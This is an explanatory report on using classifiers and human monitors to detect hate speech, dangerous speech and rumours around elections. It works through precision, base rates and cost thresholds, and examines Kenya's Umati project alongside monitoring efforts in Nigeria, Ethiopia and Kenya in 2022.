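# AI detection of dangerous speech and rumours during elections: uses, errors and harm to the people reported

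## Dangerous speech, rumours and the cost of a wrong flag

Election monitors, social media companies and state bodies use software to search online posts and citizens' messages for signs that an election may turn violent. They look for speech that could set one group against another, for rumours, and for reports of attacks already under way. Kenya was an early site of this work. Violence after the country's December 2007 election killed more than 1,200 people and drove over 600,000 from their homes, and *Building an Intelligent Umati Monitor* (2015), a report from the Nairobi technology centre iHub, lists hate speech among the things that contributed to it. Kenyan monitors at first read posts by hand, but nobody can read everything on a large platform. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a record of a single day on Twitter, 21 September 2022, which held about 375 million tweets.

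Detection software makes two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is a harmless item that it flags, and a *false negative* is a harmful item that it misses. During an election, either can lead to deaths. Police or a mob may come for someone who did nothing, or a call to attack a neighbourhood may go unnoticed until the attack. How sure a monitor has to be before acting on a flag depends on the quality of the software, but at least as much on how rare harmful posts are and on what happens to a post after it is flagged.

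### From a post to a decision

These systems differ in country and language but share four steps. First, someone collects posts from chosen pages, posts that contain certain keywords, or *crowdsourced reports*, which are accounts of events from members of the public rather than trained observers, sent directly or taken from their public posts. Next, a *classifier*, a program that assigns a text to a category such as "hate" or "not hate", scores each item and flags those above a set score, the *threshold*. People then review the flagged items. Finally, a monitor may publish an item in a report or on a map, a platform may remove it, or either may refer it to the police or election officials. Umati, a project that monitored Kenya's 2013 election, sent distress calls it found online to a citizen-reporting system whose partners could alert the police.

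Most research on detection stops before the decision about what to do with a post. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) points out that platforms have to choose between allowing a post, flagging it, removing it and sending it to a human reviewer, with few reviewers available and some errors more harmful than others. A classifier that scores well in the laboratory can still perform badly once its scores trigger actions.

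Errors enter at every step. The choice of sources determines how much of the material is harmful to begin with. User reports can also mislead. Chala (2026), in *From Detection to Counterspeech*, interviewed 20 Ethiopian fact-checkers and counter-speakers, who described rival political groups reporting each other's posts in bulk. A post that was doing well would suddenly attract a wave of reports, and the platforms treated these like any others. Human reviewers don't settle every case either. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had three trained native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, but nobody can take back a name entered in a police file or an address that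 thousands of people have seen on a public map.

### Hate speech, incitement, dangerous speech and rumour

*Hate speech* attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group. The Dangerous Speech Project observes in its *Practical Guide* that "I hate you" is not hate speech because it refers to no group. The groups covered vary by country. Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Act of 2008 covers ethnic hatred but not religion or gender, while South Africa's law extends to pregnancy, marital status and language. Most countries do not ban hate speech as such but punish related acts like incitement to hatred.

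The choice of definition changes the numbers too. HateDay counted attacks on political groups as hate and found that an average of 0.7% of tweets were hateful across eight languages and four countries. The later Twitter audit used tweets from the same day but followed Twitter's own policy, which protected groups such as races, religions and genders. It found an average of 0.29% across the eight languages. The two averages cover different samples, so the definition may not explain the whole gap. Still, party supporters are an obvious target during an election, and a system built on the narrower definition will miss many attacks on them.

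*Incitement* is speech that urges others to commit violence or another unlawful act. International law sets a high bar for punishing it. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) sets out a six-part test, taken from the UN's Rabat Plan of Action, and a statement must satisfy all six parts to be serious enough to be a crime. UN guidance in the Carter Center's election-standards collection lists the parts as the context, the speaker, the speaker's intent, the content and form, the extent of the speech, and the likelihood, including imminence, of actual harm. Direct and public incitement to genocide is a separate crime under the Genocide Convention and the Rome Statute of the International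 Criminal Court (UNHCR, *Special considerations for hate speech*).

*Dangerous speech* is a term from Susan Benesch, founder of the Dangerous Speech Project, for any expression that raises the risk that its audience will condone or take part in violence against another group. The Project stresses that the term overlaps only partly with hate speech. Many hateful posts move nobody to violence, and a message with no hatred in it can be dangerous because it spreads fear. Intent matters less than it does for the crime of incitement, because a frightened person who passes on a warning in good faith may do as much damage as a propagandist. The Project's guide says that no country's penal code makes dangerous speech a crime and that none should. The concept is meant to help prevent violence, so using it as grounds for arrest changes its purpose.

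A *rumour* is a claim that circulates before anyone has verified it. *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (2017) treats the lack of verification at the time of posting as the defining feature, though some other recent studies define the word differently. A rumour may later prove true, prove false or stay unresolved. *Learning Reporting Dynamics during Breaking News for Rumour Detection in Social Media* (2016) quotes a definition that links rumours to ambiguity and danger, where people use them to make sense of a threat.

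A rumour can also be dangerous speech. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defusing Hate* (2016) explains that rumours of an attack planned by a rival group can make violence against that group look like self-defence. Researchers call this pattern "accusation in a mirror", after a propaganda manual found in Rwanda that advised accusing the enemy of the violence one hopes to commit. A message saying that men from the next village are coming tonight insults nobody and urges nothing, so a hate speech classifier will probably let it through. The wording alone doesn't show whether the message is true. It may lead to killing if it is false, but if it is true it may be the recipients' only warning, and suppressing it would leave them unprotected.

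### Why one post is not enough

Benesch's method for judging how dangerous a message is has five elements: the speaker who made or spread it, the audience that received it, the content that might convince them, the social and historical context, and the means of dissemination. In The Markup's interview *The Alarming Rise of Dangerous Speech* (2023), Benesch said, "You can't make a list of words that count as dangerous speech."

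The Dangerous Speech Project's guide gives an example from Kenya of how context can make ordinary words dangerous. During the attacks that followed the December 2007 vote, some Kalenjin speakers referred to Kikuyu people as *madoadoa*, Swahili for "spots", that had to be removed. Radio broadcasts urged listeners to "clear the weeds". Both phrases are harmless in ordinary use. They became threats because of a history of violence between the groups, an audience that already felt under threat, speakers it trusted and a medium that reached it in its own language. Influential speakers need not hold office, and on a messaging app the most persuasive one may be a relative.

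According to the guide, only inflammatory content and a susceptible audience are always necessary among the five elements. An anonymous leaflet, for example, can be dangerous. Danger is also a matter of degree, and the analyst ends by making an educated guess about where a message falls on a scale. Under the guide, this requires extensive knowledge of the language, culture and social conditions.

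A classifier that reads a single post has little information beyond the content. It may learn from training data that a certain word often appears in hateful posts, which gives it a trace of the context, but it has no information about the audience's fears or the speaker's standing. In *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022), annotators could label a text "dangerous" only if the content called for harm, the speaker had great influence, the audience had grievances to exploit, the target group was historically disadvantaged and the means of spreading the text were influential. The last four conditions are facts about the world outside the text. (The rule is stricter than Benesch's, which requires two elements.) *Understanding and Detecting Dangerous Speech in Social Media* (Alshehri, Nagoudi and Abdul-Mageed, 2020), an early attempt to detect dangerous speech from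 the text of posts, reached a macro F1 of 59.6% (the F1 score, explained below, averaged over the categories). Models have improved since then, and a large language model, a general text model that follows written instructions, can take account of background facts if given them. Platforms hold some of those facts, such as a user's history and the conversation around a post. Outside monitors usually do not, so in practice a human reviewer has to supply most of the information about the other four conditions.

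### What 91% precision becomes in a real stream

Four measures describe how well a classifier works. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. *Recall* is the share of truly harmful items that the classifier flags. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) gives them as formulas, where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives:

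precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

A cautious system has high precision and low recall, so it raises few false alarms but misses a lot. An aggressive system has low precision and high recall. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is closer to the lower figure. The *base rate* is the share of harmful items among all the items examined. It is a property of the material, not the classifier, and it affects how many flags are wrong more than anything else does.

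Chala audited three classifiers on Ethiopian posts. The best one for Amharic caught 212 of 331 hateful posts, a recall of 64%, and wrongly flagged 20 of the 139 others. Of its 232 flags, 212 were correct, a precision of 91%, and its F1 was 0.75. From these figures, a monitor might think nine in ten flags are safe to act on.

But 70% of the Amharic posts in the test were hateful, a far higher share than in any ordinary stream of posts. Suppose the same classifier is run on 100,000 posts, of which 1% are hateful. That is higher than the rates HateDay found in Kenya (0.2%) and Nigeria (0.3%), but lower than in India (1.7%). The classifier would catch 64% of the 1,000 hateful posts. It would also flag 14.4% of the harmless posts, the same rate as in the audit (20 in 139).

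| | Hateful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 640 | 14,245 | 14,885 |
| Not flagged | 360 | 84,755 | 85,115 |
| All | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision has fallen from 91% to about 4%. Nothing about the classifier has changed, and its recall is the same; there are simply 99 harmless posts for every hateful one, and a modest error rate on a huge group swamps a good hit rate on a tiny one. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of harmless posts flagged, the general formula is

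precision = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

At HateDay's rate for Kenya, under 1% of flags would be correct, and at its rate for India, about 7%. Calls to violence are rarer still. The Twitter audit put violent hate at 0.025% of tweets, and at that rate only 16 of the classifier's roughly 14,400 flags would be violent posts, or one in 900. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, does not reveal this problem. The classifier scores 85% on the 100,000 posts, while a program that never flagged anything would score 99%.

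The calculation probably overstates the number of wrong flags because the audit's harmless posts were harder to classify than most. Chala drew the corpus from activist pages, influencers and ordinary users around events such as the war in Tigray and the killing of the singer Hachalu Hundessa. Of the classifier's 20 false positives, 17 were *counterspeech*, which answers or challenges hate speech and often quotes it. Posts about football or the price of onions are much easier to clear. If the classifier wrongly flagged ordinary posts only a tenth as often, 1,000 hateful posts in 100,000 would give about 1,400 wrong flags and a precision of 31%, well above 4% but well below 91%. During an election, when a larger share of ordinary talk is angry and political, the true figure presumably lies between 4% and 31%.

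Tests on random samples of tweets support the same conclusion without extrapolation. HateDay measured average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The models it tested averaged 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on randomly drawn tweets. Many false alarms came from posts that were rude but did not attack a group, and others from posts that reported hate, such as one asking whether a political scientist had really called Ukrainians "subhumans". In the Twitter audit, no threshold in any language gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a large language model that OpenAI released in late 2025, caught most of the hate but with very low precision. Better models should narrow the gap, but Tonneau and colleagues expect the blurred line between hate and mere offence to limit the improvement, since even human annotators only moderately agree on it.

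The same models did well at ranking posts. About half of all hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores, so a monitor can have people review the highest-scoring posts first. HateDay estimates that reviewing 1% of a day's tweets would catch 20 to 40% of the hateful ones in most of the languages and countries. Catching more than 80%, however, would mean reading at least 10% of everything posted, or 19,300 tweets a day for Kenya and 5.1 million for English.

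### The people who pay for an error

A wrong flag and a missed one hurt different people, and at least five groups are at risk.

A wrong flag first affects the person who wrote the post, who may well have quoted a slur in order to condemn it, since classifiers react to words more than to purpose. Chala's interviewees described avoiding certain phrases, even when they needed to discuss them, because they expected the system to punish the post. The risk is greater when the flag goes to the state. The Dangerous Speech Project's guide reports that authorities have misused hate speech laws to punish journalists, dissenters and minorities in countries as different as Hungary, India, Rwanda, Kazakhstan and Bahrain. It also warns that people who have no peaceful way to voice a grievance may become more likely to turn to violence. A false positive can therefore add to the danger the system is meant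 to reduce.

False accusations can also harm people who have posted nothing. A crowdsourced report may name an official as a ballot thief or a stranger as an attacker, and the accused person may not know the report exists. According to the guide, mobs in India had lynched 33 innocent people since 2017 after false rumours of roving child traffickers. A monitor who publishes or forwards an unverified accusation gives it an authority that the original message lacked, and a classifier's score for hatefulness does not show whether the accusation is true.

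Many reports also include a location, either as a *geotag*, coordinates attached to the report, or through *geocoding*, in which software turns a place name into coordinates. People at that location face a risk even if nobody names them. Attackers can use it to find where a frightened group is sheltering, and if it is wrong, police or a crowd seeking revenge can end up on the wrong street.

People who submit reports also face risks. Someone who tells a monitoring group about armed men in a small town may be one of the few people who could have seen them, so the details of the report can identify the source even without a name. Chala's study mentions retaliation as one of the dangers facing volunteers who flag and respond to hate in Ethiopia, and one investigator there treats security as part of the job.

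Missed threats leave the people they target unprotected. In the Twitter audit, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months after they were posted, including several open calls for mass violence, and the platform had removed violent hate no faster than other hate. Much of this was due to a shortage of reviewers rather than a failure of detection. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that the reported number of moderators, working with the best public models, would have prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms. A user whose post is removed can complain, but the target of a missed threat may never learn that a system checked it and did not flag it. Chala notes that when a classifier cannot process a language at all, the platform's totals look the same as if there were no hate in that language.

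### The cost threshold

Decision theory offers a rule for weighing these harms. Let *p* be the probability that an item is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. Acting on the item is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Leaving it alone is a mistake with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when

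(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN,

and solving for *p* gives

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) sets out this derivation, which it takes from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. The costs need not be in money; Elkan's examples include wasted time and the severity of an illness.

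Sending a harmless post to a human reviewer takes a minute or so of their time and adds some strain to a job spent reading ugly material. If missing a hateful post is 50 times as bad, a post should go to review once its probability of being hateful exceeds 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%. This means reviewing some posts that are about 98% likely to be harmless. Banks do much the same when they hold up a large card payment that is probably legitimate, an example Elkan gives.

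If giving an innocent person's name to the police is four times as bad as missing a guilty one, the threshold for referral is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. The ratios of 50 and 4 are illustrative, and reasonable people will choose others, but the thresholds for review and referral stay far apart across a wide range of ratios. If a miss is 20 to 100 times as bad as a review, the threshold for review is between 5% and 1%. If a false accusation is two to ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold for referral is between 67% and 91%. One classifier therefore needs different thresholds for different uses, and a flag that justifies a review may fall far short of justifying a referral.

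The rule works only on real probabilities, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Ling and Sheng warn that some classifiers rank items well but estimate probabilities badly, so the user has to find the right cut-off by testing on labelled examples. Elkan adds that a probability holds only for the base rate in the training data. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts gives a post a 90% chance of being hateful, which is odds of 9 to 1. In a stream where 1% of posts are hateful, the prior odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for this post fall to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. The probability is about 8%, which is enough to send the post to a reviewer but not to report it to the police. The correction assumes that hateful and harmless posts each look the same in the stream as in the training data, which is doubtful during a campaign.

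A more serious objection is that the formula adds up losses that fall on different people. A false positive harms an innocent author and a miss may harm a family in another district, though neither chose the ratio between those harms. Criminal law largely rejects this trade-off. Under the Rabat test, a statement has to pass each part separately, so grave potential harm cannot make up for missing intent. Ling and Sheng's version also assumes that every miss does equal harm, but missing a threat from a politician with a million followers plainly matters more than missing one from an account with ten. These are reasons to treat the rule as a minimum standard, under which those who act on flags should at least be able to say what ratio of harms their threshold implies.

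Under this rule, the posts flagged among the 100,000 are worth sending to reviewers, because their precision of about 4% is above the 2% bar. If three people read each post at 100 posts an hour, the pace that the Twitter audit assumed, reviewing the 14,885 flags takes about 450 hours. If the reviewers correctly confirm nine in ten of the hateful posts and wrongly confirm one in twenty of the harmless ones, 576 hateful posts and 712 harmless ones remain. That is a precision of 45%, so a monitor who forwarded them all to the police would still be wrong more often than right. A second, independent review with the same error rates would raise precision to about 94%, above the 80% bar, but lose another 58 of the hateful posts. The assumption of independence is weak, because a proverb or quotation that misled the classifier and the first reviewers is likely to mislead the second reviewers as well.

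## Umati: tracking dangerous speech in Kenya's 2013 election

Kenyans voted peacefully on 27 December 2007. Three days later, the incumbent president, Mwai Kibaki, abruptly took the oath for a new term while five electoral commissioners were publicly alleging fraud. Benesch (2014) recounts in *Countering Dangerous Speech to Prevent Mass Violence During Kenya's 2013 Elections* that the government then ordered television stations to stop broadcasting live, and that fighting broke out almost at once. The official inquiry, summarised in the *Kriegler and Waki Reports on 2007 Elections*, found that the odd way officials announced the result had fed rumours and contributed significantly to the violence. Four years later, according to Human Rights Watch, the state had prosecuted only a handful of the at least 1,133 killings.

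Radio took much of the blame. According to Human Rights House, a report by Kenya's human rights commission named three local-language stations as instruments of the violence, and one of them allegedly let callers spread hate on its phone-in programmes. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court (ICC) charged Joshua arap Sang, a presenter on the Kalenjin-language station Kass FM, with crimes against humanity. According to the Coalition for the ICC's *William Ruto and Joshua Sang*, the prosecutors alleged that Sang used his show to incite hatred, announce meetings and broadcast false news of murders. The trial ended in April 2016 with neither a conviction nor an acquittal. According to the ICC's *Ruto and Sang case* (2016), two of the three judges found the evidence too weak to convict, and one of those two added that interference with witnesses might explain the weakness. The court therefore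 never settled the best-known claim that broadcasts caused killings in Kenya. iHub notes that there are few documented cases of hate speech leading to violence in those months.

Text messages and websites carried similar material. David Kobia, who ran Mashada, one of Kenya's oldest online forums, closed it in January 2008 because even newly hired moderators could not control it. Hardly anyone kept a record of what people had written. iHub and the crowdsourcing company Ushahidi set out to keep one for the next election, in March 2013. They called the project Umati, Swahili for "crowd".

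### How the monitors worked

The first phase, Umati I, ran from September 2012 to May 2013 and relied on human monitors. iHub's *Umati* (2013) describes five, one for each of the four largest ethnic groups (Kikuyu, Luhya, Kalenjin and Luo) and one for Swahili and Sheng, a slang that mixes Swahili with English. A Somali monitor joined in February 2013, a month before the vote. Including English, the project covered eight languages. The government was reportedly using software for the same job, but iHub's research manager, Angela Crandall, told ITWeb Africa that software might fail to interpret hate speech in the various vernaculars (*Kenya's online hate speech 'spiked' before March elections*). Very few of the statements collected were purely in an ethnic language. Most were in English, Swahili or Sheng, and many of iHub's published examples switch language mid-sentence.

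Each monitor read blogs, newspaper comments, Facebook pages and Twitter for eight hours a day. A statement qualified if it attacked a group, or a person as a member of a group, and also either called for harm or contained one of three "hallmarks" that Benesch had found in speech before earlier massacres. The hallmarks are comparing people to animals or vermin, claiming that another group is about to attack, and claiming that outsiders are spoiling the purity of one's own group. Calling a candidate an idiot did not qualify. In a small iHub survey in May 2013, however, people counted personal insults and negative remarks about politicians as hate speech.

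The monitor then pasted the statement into an online form with 17 questions. Some covered facts, such as the link, the speaker's name, the language and any place where the threatened harm was to happen. Others required the monitor to judge whether the text used a proverb or coded phrase, who was most likely to act on it, how much influence the speaker had and how inflammatory the words were.

The work was dull and unpleasant. Monitors used four or five programs to save a single statement. iHub offered them free counselling and extra leave but still had to replace or retrain people after three to five months. False alarms and misses continued throughout.

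### Scoring a statement

Umati classed each statement as offensive, moderately dangerous or extremely dangerous, based on two scores, each from 1 to 3. M measured how inflammatory the content was, and N measured the speaker's influence on the audience.

In an invented example, an ordinary commenter posts "Hill people are lazy. No shop in this town should hire them" and gets two likes. The post qualifies because it targets a group and urges discrimination. Under iHub's scoring guide, a call to discriminate gets an M of 1 or 2, and a call to riot or loot gets 2 or 3. A call to evict, beat or kill always gets 3, as do claims of an impending attack or of spoiled purity. The monitor judges this post a mild case and gives it M = 1. The commenter has little influence, so N = 1, and the post goes into the offensive category.

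iHub's 2015 report gives the sorting rule as a written formula and in a diagram of the process, but M and N are swapped between the two.

| Statement | M | N | Written formula | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No shop should hire hill people", from an ordinary commenter | 1 | 1 | Offensive | Offensive |
| The same words, from a popular politician | 1 | 3 | Moderately dangerous | Extremely dangerous |
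| "Hill people must leave this town", from an ordinary commenter | 3 | 1 | Extremely dangerous | Moderately dangerous |

The versions disagree on four of the nine possible combinations. The written formula always puts the most inflammatory content in the top category, whoever wrote it, while the diagram always puts statements by the most influential speakers there, even mild ones. The 2013 report seems closer to the diagram, since it describes some very inflammatory statements as only moderately dangerous because the speaker had limited influence.

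The inconsistency between the two rules matters because iHub forwarded statements classed as extremely dangerous to the citizen-reporting system, Uchaguzi, and so potentially to the police. The rules differ on how to classify an eviction call from someone without much influence. Such calls were probably common, since iHub found that the most active users of dangerous speech were ordinary commenters. It is unclear which rule the monitors applied in 2013.

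Monitors also made mistakes that did not come from either rule. iHub later found several calls to evict people in the *offensive* bucket, where a statement with M = 3 can never go, presumably because someone had scored the content too low. Staff had to go through the data again, and iHub concluded that there was a large margin of error and that the work was "more an art than an exact science".

A more serious weakness is that the formula, by iHub's account, covers three of Benesch's five elements: content, context and speaker. It has no separate score for the audience's susceptibility, which Benesch's guide treats as always necessary.

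### Much violent speech, little violence

Umati I collected over 7,000 statements in eight months. One in four was a call to kill, beat or forcibly evict people because of their group, a much higher proportion than the team had expected. Yet Kenya remained largely peaceful through the election of 4 March 2013, five tense days of counting and a court challenge to the result.

Benesch gives a total of 5,683 statements, while Okune, Mak'Anyengo and colleagues (2018), in *Umati*, a retrospective by members of the team, give more than 6,600. Most of the statements were on Facebook. iHub found 90% there and 3% on Twitter, and Benesch reports over 83% and under 5%. The team's preferred explanation for the gap was "KOT cuffing", named after the hashtag for Kenyans on Twitter, in which Twitter users ridiculed offenders until they retracted a post or even closed their accounts. Benesch adds that people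 on Twitter expect strangers to read their posts, while people on Facebook often believe they are among friends. Both explanations are plausible, but neither had been tested. The figures also depend on which pages the monitors chose to read, so they do not measure how hateful each platform was.

If the calls to violence are treated as predictions, nearly all of them were false alarms. iHub concluded that online hate speech cannot by itself serve as a precursor of violence. Even this modest conclusion can be disputed in several ways.

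One explanation is that the warnings were right and Kenyans acted on them. Violence was a real possibility, since more than 477 people had died in clashes between communities during 2012 and early 2013, and separatists killed at least 13 on the eve of the vote. Clergy, footballers, soldiers and a paint company campaigned for peace. Broadcasters withheld news of the separatist attacks until hours after voting began. The ICC cases probably deterred some would-be inciters, and the losing candidate, Raila Odinga, went to the Supreme Court and agreed to accept its ruling. Umati's staff helped start Nipe Ukweli ("Give me truth"), a campaign encouraging people to refute false rumours. They had a good example to follow from Mombasa, where tweets claimed that a church was burning after a Muslim cleric's death, and someone posted a photograph of the church, intact, with the words "Stop the lies!"

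Benesch thinks it undeniable that all this speech against violence together helped to keep the country calm, but says that nobody can measure what each effort contributed. The argument also cannot be tested if violence would have confirmed the warnings and peace is taken to show that prevention worked. Some Kenyans felt that the campaign for calm had suppressed legitimate dissent about the result.

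A second explanation is that online speech mostly reflects existing tension. The timing supports this, since Umati's spikes followed offline events, including grenade attacks, opinion polls, a strike by minibus drivers and a defeat for the football club Gor Mahia. The largest rise came after the vote. Between February and March, ITWeb Africa reports, extremely dangerous statements rose from 197 to 321 and offensive ones from 122 to 405. Umati had added weekend shifts, which inflated the totals, but HumanIPO, in *Kenya* (2013), quotes the team as finding that the number doubled even without them. So violent talk peaked in a month when Kenya was mostly quiet. Nanjira Sambuli, then iHub's research lead, calls online speech a window into offline conversations.

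Online speech in 2013 also reached a different audience from the political speeches of 2007. Only about 35% of Kenyans were online in early 2013, and roughly half of those used Facebook, most of them city people with more schooling and money than average. The Kalenjin politicians who in 2007 spoke of Kikuyu neighbours as "grass" to be cut were addressing rural supporters who lived beside Kikuyu. Someone in a Nairobi office who read a similar phrase on Facebook may have been just as angry, but was less likely to have a target next door. Online calls for violence could still do harm, because an angry reaction to one attack can help to cause the next, and Umati's counts cannot rule that out.

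The third explanation concerns the sample, and its arithmetic seems sound. The monitors saved only hateful statements and did not count ordinary posts, so "one in four" is a share of the hateful statements they found.

Gagliardone told Berhane (2016) that most projects had collected only the most extreme speech, which can make online conversation as a whole look harmful. Counting all posts can give a very different picture.

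Umati kept only offensive, hate and dangerous speech, whereas *Mechachal* (Gagliardone, Pohjonen and colleagues, 2016) counted every statement in its sample. It sampled more than 13,000 statements from 1,055 Facebook pages around Ethiopia's May 2015 election and classed 1.5% as offensive, 0.4% as hate speech and 0.3% as dangerous speech. Dangerous speech made up about one in seven of the statements in those three categories, but only about one in 330 of all statements, or about 40 in the whole sample. The researchers judged that none of those 40 or so carried a high risk that the speakers or their followers would commit violence.

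The sampling problem explains why a high percentage need not mean that the country was close to widespread violence, but it doesn't show whether any particular call was dangerous. Finding that out would require comparing the calls with what happened in the places they named. Umati's form recorded those places. Comparing threats with later attacks in each district would show far more about whether the calls predicted violence than comparing one national total with one national outcome.

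### The tools of Umati II

The second phase, which began in July 2013, was meant to automate as much of this work as possible. Expanding manual monitoring was expensive because every new monitor needed training, a desk and a computer. iHub planned seven tools and reported on the progress of each in July 2015.

| Tool | Job | Status in July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Trawler | Search chosen pages and accounts continuously | In use for Facebook, Twitter and the comment service Disqus |
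| Sieve | Discard everything except potentially dangerous statements | Incomplete |
| Tagger | Fill in the form's details | Could only label Twitter data true or false |
| Online Database | Store statements for staff and partners | In use |
| Bucket | Apply the sorting formula | Incomplete |
| Report Generator | Analyse the data | In use |
| Messenger | Send findings to partners and the public | In use |

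The tools for collecting, storing and passing on material worked, but those for assessing it were unfinished. The Sieve used regular expressions, which are patterns for matching strings of characters, to find words that might be discriminatory. The Report Generator ran an outside sentiment-analysis service, which estimates whether a text is positive or negative. That let the team follow the mood on Twitter after the attack in the town of Mpeketoni, for example, but being unhappy about a massacre does not make a tweet dangerous.

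iHub never meant to remove the monitors. Software would look for attacks on groups and calls to action, and people would decide whether a statement contained a hallmark. A regular expression can find the word "cockroach", but it cannot tell whether the writer means a neighbour or a kitchen. iHub's reasoning was that people who live in a country understand its history and unspoken meanings best. The monitors' labels would also serve as training data to improve the Sieve.

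People did the hardest part of the scoring, since two of the three hallmarks raise M straight to 3. A current language model would recognise many hallmarks that the Sieve could not.

### Nigeria, Ethiopia and after

In Nigeria, the Centre for Information Technology and Development (CITAD) adopted the method after violence following the 2011 presidential election killed hundreds. CITAD's *Traders of Hate Speech in Search of Votes* describes a trial in Osun State and a pilot during the party primaries of late 2014, before full monitoring of the 2015 elections. CITAD added questions about gender. Its findings resembled Kenya's. According to its *Report of One-Day Stakeholders' Forum on Hate Speech and the 2015 Elections*, 76% of the hate speech CITAD recorded between January and mid-March 2015 was on Facebook, and about 70% of the people spreading it used their own identity.

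CITAD used that second finding. Each monitor wrote politely to two persistent offenders about the danger of their posts and suggested other ways to make the same point. When a prominent figure said something dangerous, CITAD held press conferences to call for a retraction, and it collected peace messages from emirs in the north. Someone flagged by mistake would receive an unwanted polite message, which is much less harmful than a visit from the police. CITAD also reported cases to regulators, but when it gathered the interested parties in Abuja days before the vote, the security and law enforcement agencies did not take part in the session reserved for them. It kept monitoring in later years, and *387 cases of hate speech tracked during Bayelsa, Kogi elections*, in Daily Trust, reports its count from two state governorship races.

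iHub says that monitors of Ethiopia's 2015 election also adopted its method, though the Mechachal researchers changed its purpose from catching dangerous statements to measuring how common they were. Their results differ from Umati's on who was speaking. In Kenya, Benesch reports, 94% of those who posted hateful or dangerous speech were "identifiable", while *Mechachal* found that 92% of dangerous statements came from people hiding their identity. Part of the gap is definition, because Umati counted anyone with a consistent pseudonym as identifiable. A monitor in Ethiopia who wanted to try CITAD's approach would have had far fewer real names to write to.

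Sambuli lists further projects in Myanmar and South Sudan that iHub supported. The Kenyan government set up a task force to review the hate speech law, and Okune and colleagues believe Umati contributed to that decision, though they say they could not prove it. According to their retrospective, iHub's research arm ran from 2011 to 2017. The collection tools went onto GitHub, a public code-sharing site, but iHub planned to share the collected statements only with researchers who accepted its honour code.

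## Kenya 2022: flags sent to platforms and to the state

In 2013 Umati passed its worst cases to the citizen-reporting system Uchaguzi. By the general election of 9 August 2022, Kenyan monitors could report posts directly to Twitter, to Facebook's owner Meta, and to the National Cohesion and Integration Commission (NCIC), a state body that Parliament created in 2008 to promote good relations between ethnic groups. Depending on who received it, the same flag could lead to a warning label on a post or a criminal file on its author.

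### How MAPEMA found its cases

The UN and the German government paid for much of the monitoring through a consortium called MAPEMA. Its members were Code for Africa, which did the monitoring and fact-checking; the youth media company Shujaaz; and AIfluence, a firm that works with social media influencers. According to the project's evaluation, *End Term Evaluation Report for the Project on Enhancing Early Warning* (Kabongah, 2023), the NCIC had previously lacked forensic tools and had too few staff to monitor social media.

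Code for Africa's *Online Election Monitoring in Kenya* describes how analysts merged the NCIC's hate terms with their own list and added new ones, producing a lexicon of 169 words and phrases. They also drew up a watchlist of 15,980 candidates and other political actors and found 6,199 of them on social media, mostly on Facebook. (The figures for Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and TikTok add up to 6,199, so the total may count accounts rather than people, with some candidates counted twice.) When a post from a watched account went viral, software alerted the analysts by email or Slack, and they reviewed the post for hate speech or incitement.

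The watchlist directed analysts to speakers with influence, which a text classifier does not do. But a call to drive out the neighbours, posted by an unknown person to a few hundred people in one town, would set off no alert unless it contained a listed word. Language was another limit. In *Helping National Partners to Counter Hate Head On*, Stephen Jackson, the UN's coordinator in Kenya, describes tracking in English, Swahili and Sheng, but not in Kikuyu, Kalenjin or Luo.

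Between 31 May and 20 October the team recorded 893 cases of hate speech and incitement, or about six a day. HateDay's figures imply that Kenyan users posted roughly 193,000 tweets on 21 September, within that period, and that about 390 of them were hateful. Six cases would be under 2% of those hateful tweets, even if every case had come from Twitter. The comparison is rough, since HateDay counted mild hate that nobody would report to a regulator, and one case may cover many copies of a post. Still, the team could not have achieved high recall, so much depended on which cases it chose. Code for Africa does not give the number of alerts that its analysts rejected, so readers cannot calculate how precise the alerts were.

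### What happened to the cases

The consortium's reports went to the government's multi-agency task force on elections, to Meta, TikTok and Twitter, and to peace groups, according to UNDP's *PBF Project Progress Report* (2023), the UN development agency's final account of the project. Twitter gave some partners access to a portal for urgent reports.

Accounts of what followed conflict. According to Kabongah's summary, tech companies and other bodies took down over 800 cases. In the evaluation's table of results, the 800 include 240 cases of false or misleading information, 126 that the project forwarded to "relevant organisations" and 60 under investigation by the NCIC and the public prosecutor. The NCIC's chief executive said only that "some" messages were taken down. Jackson puts the number of cases brought to the authorities at 890.

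If the table is right, the monitors referred about one case in six and investigators took up about one in thirteen. That drop is healthy, because a case worth recording is often not worth a police inquiry. The project's target, "increased investigation of cases", is more worrying. Kabongah counts the 60 as a success against 2017, when monitors reported 106 cases and prosecutors took 12 to court. By that measure, investigating an innocent person improves the score as much as investigating a guilty one.

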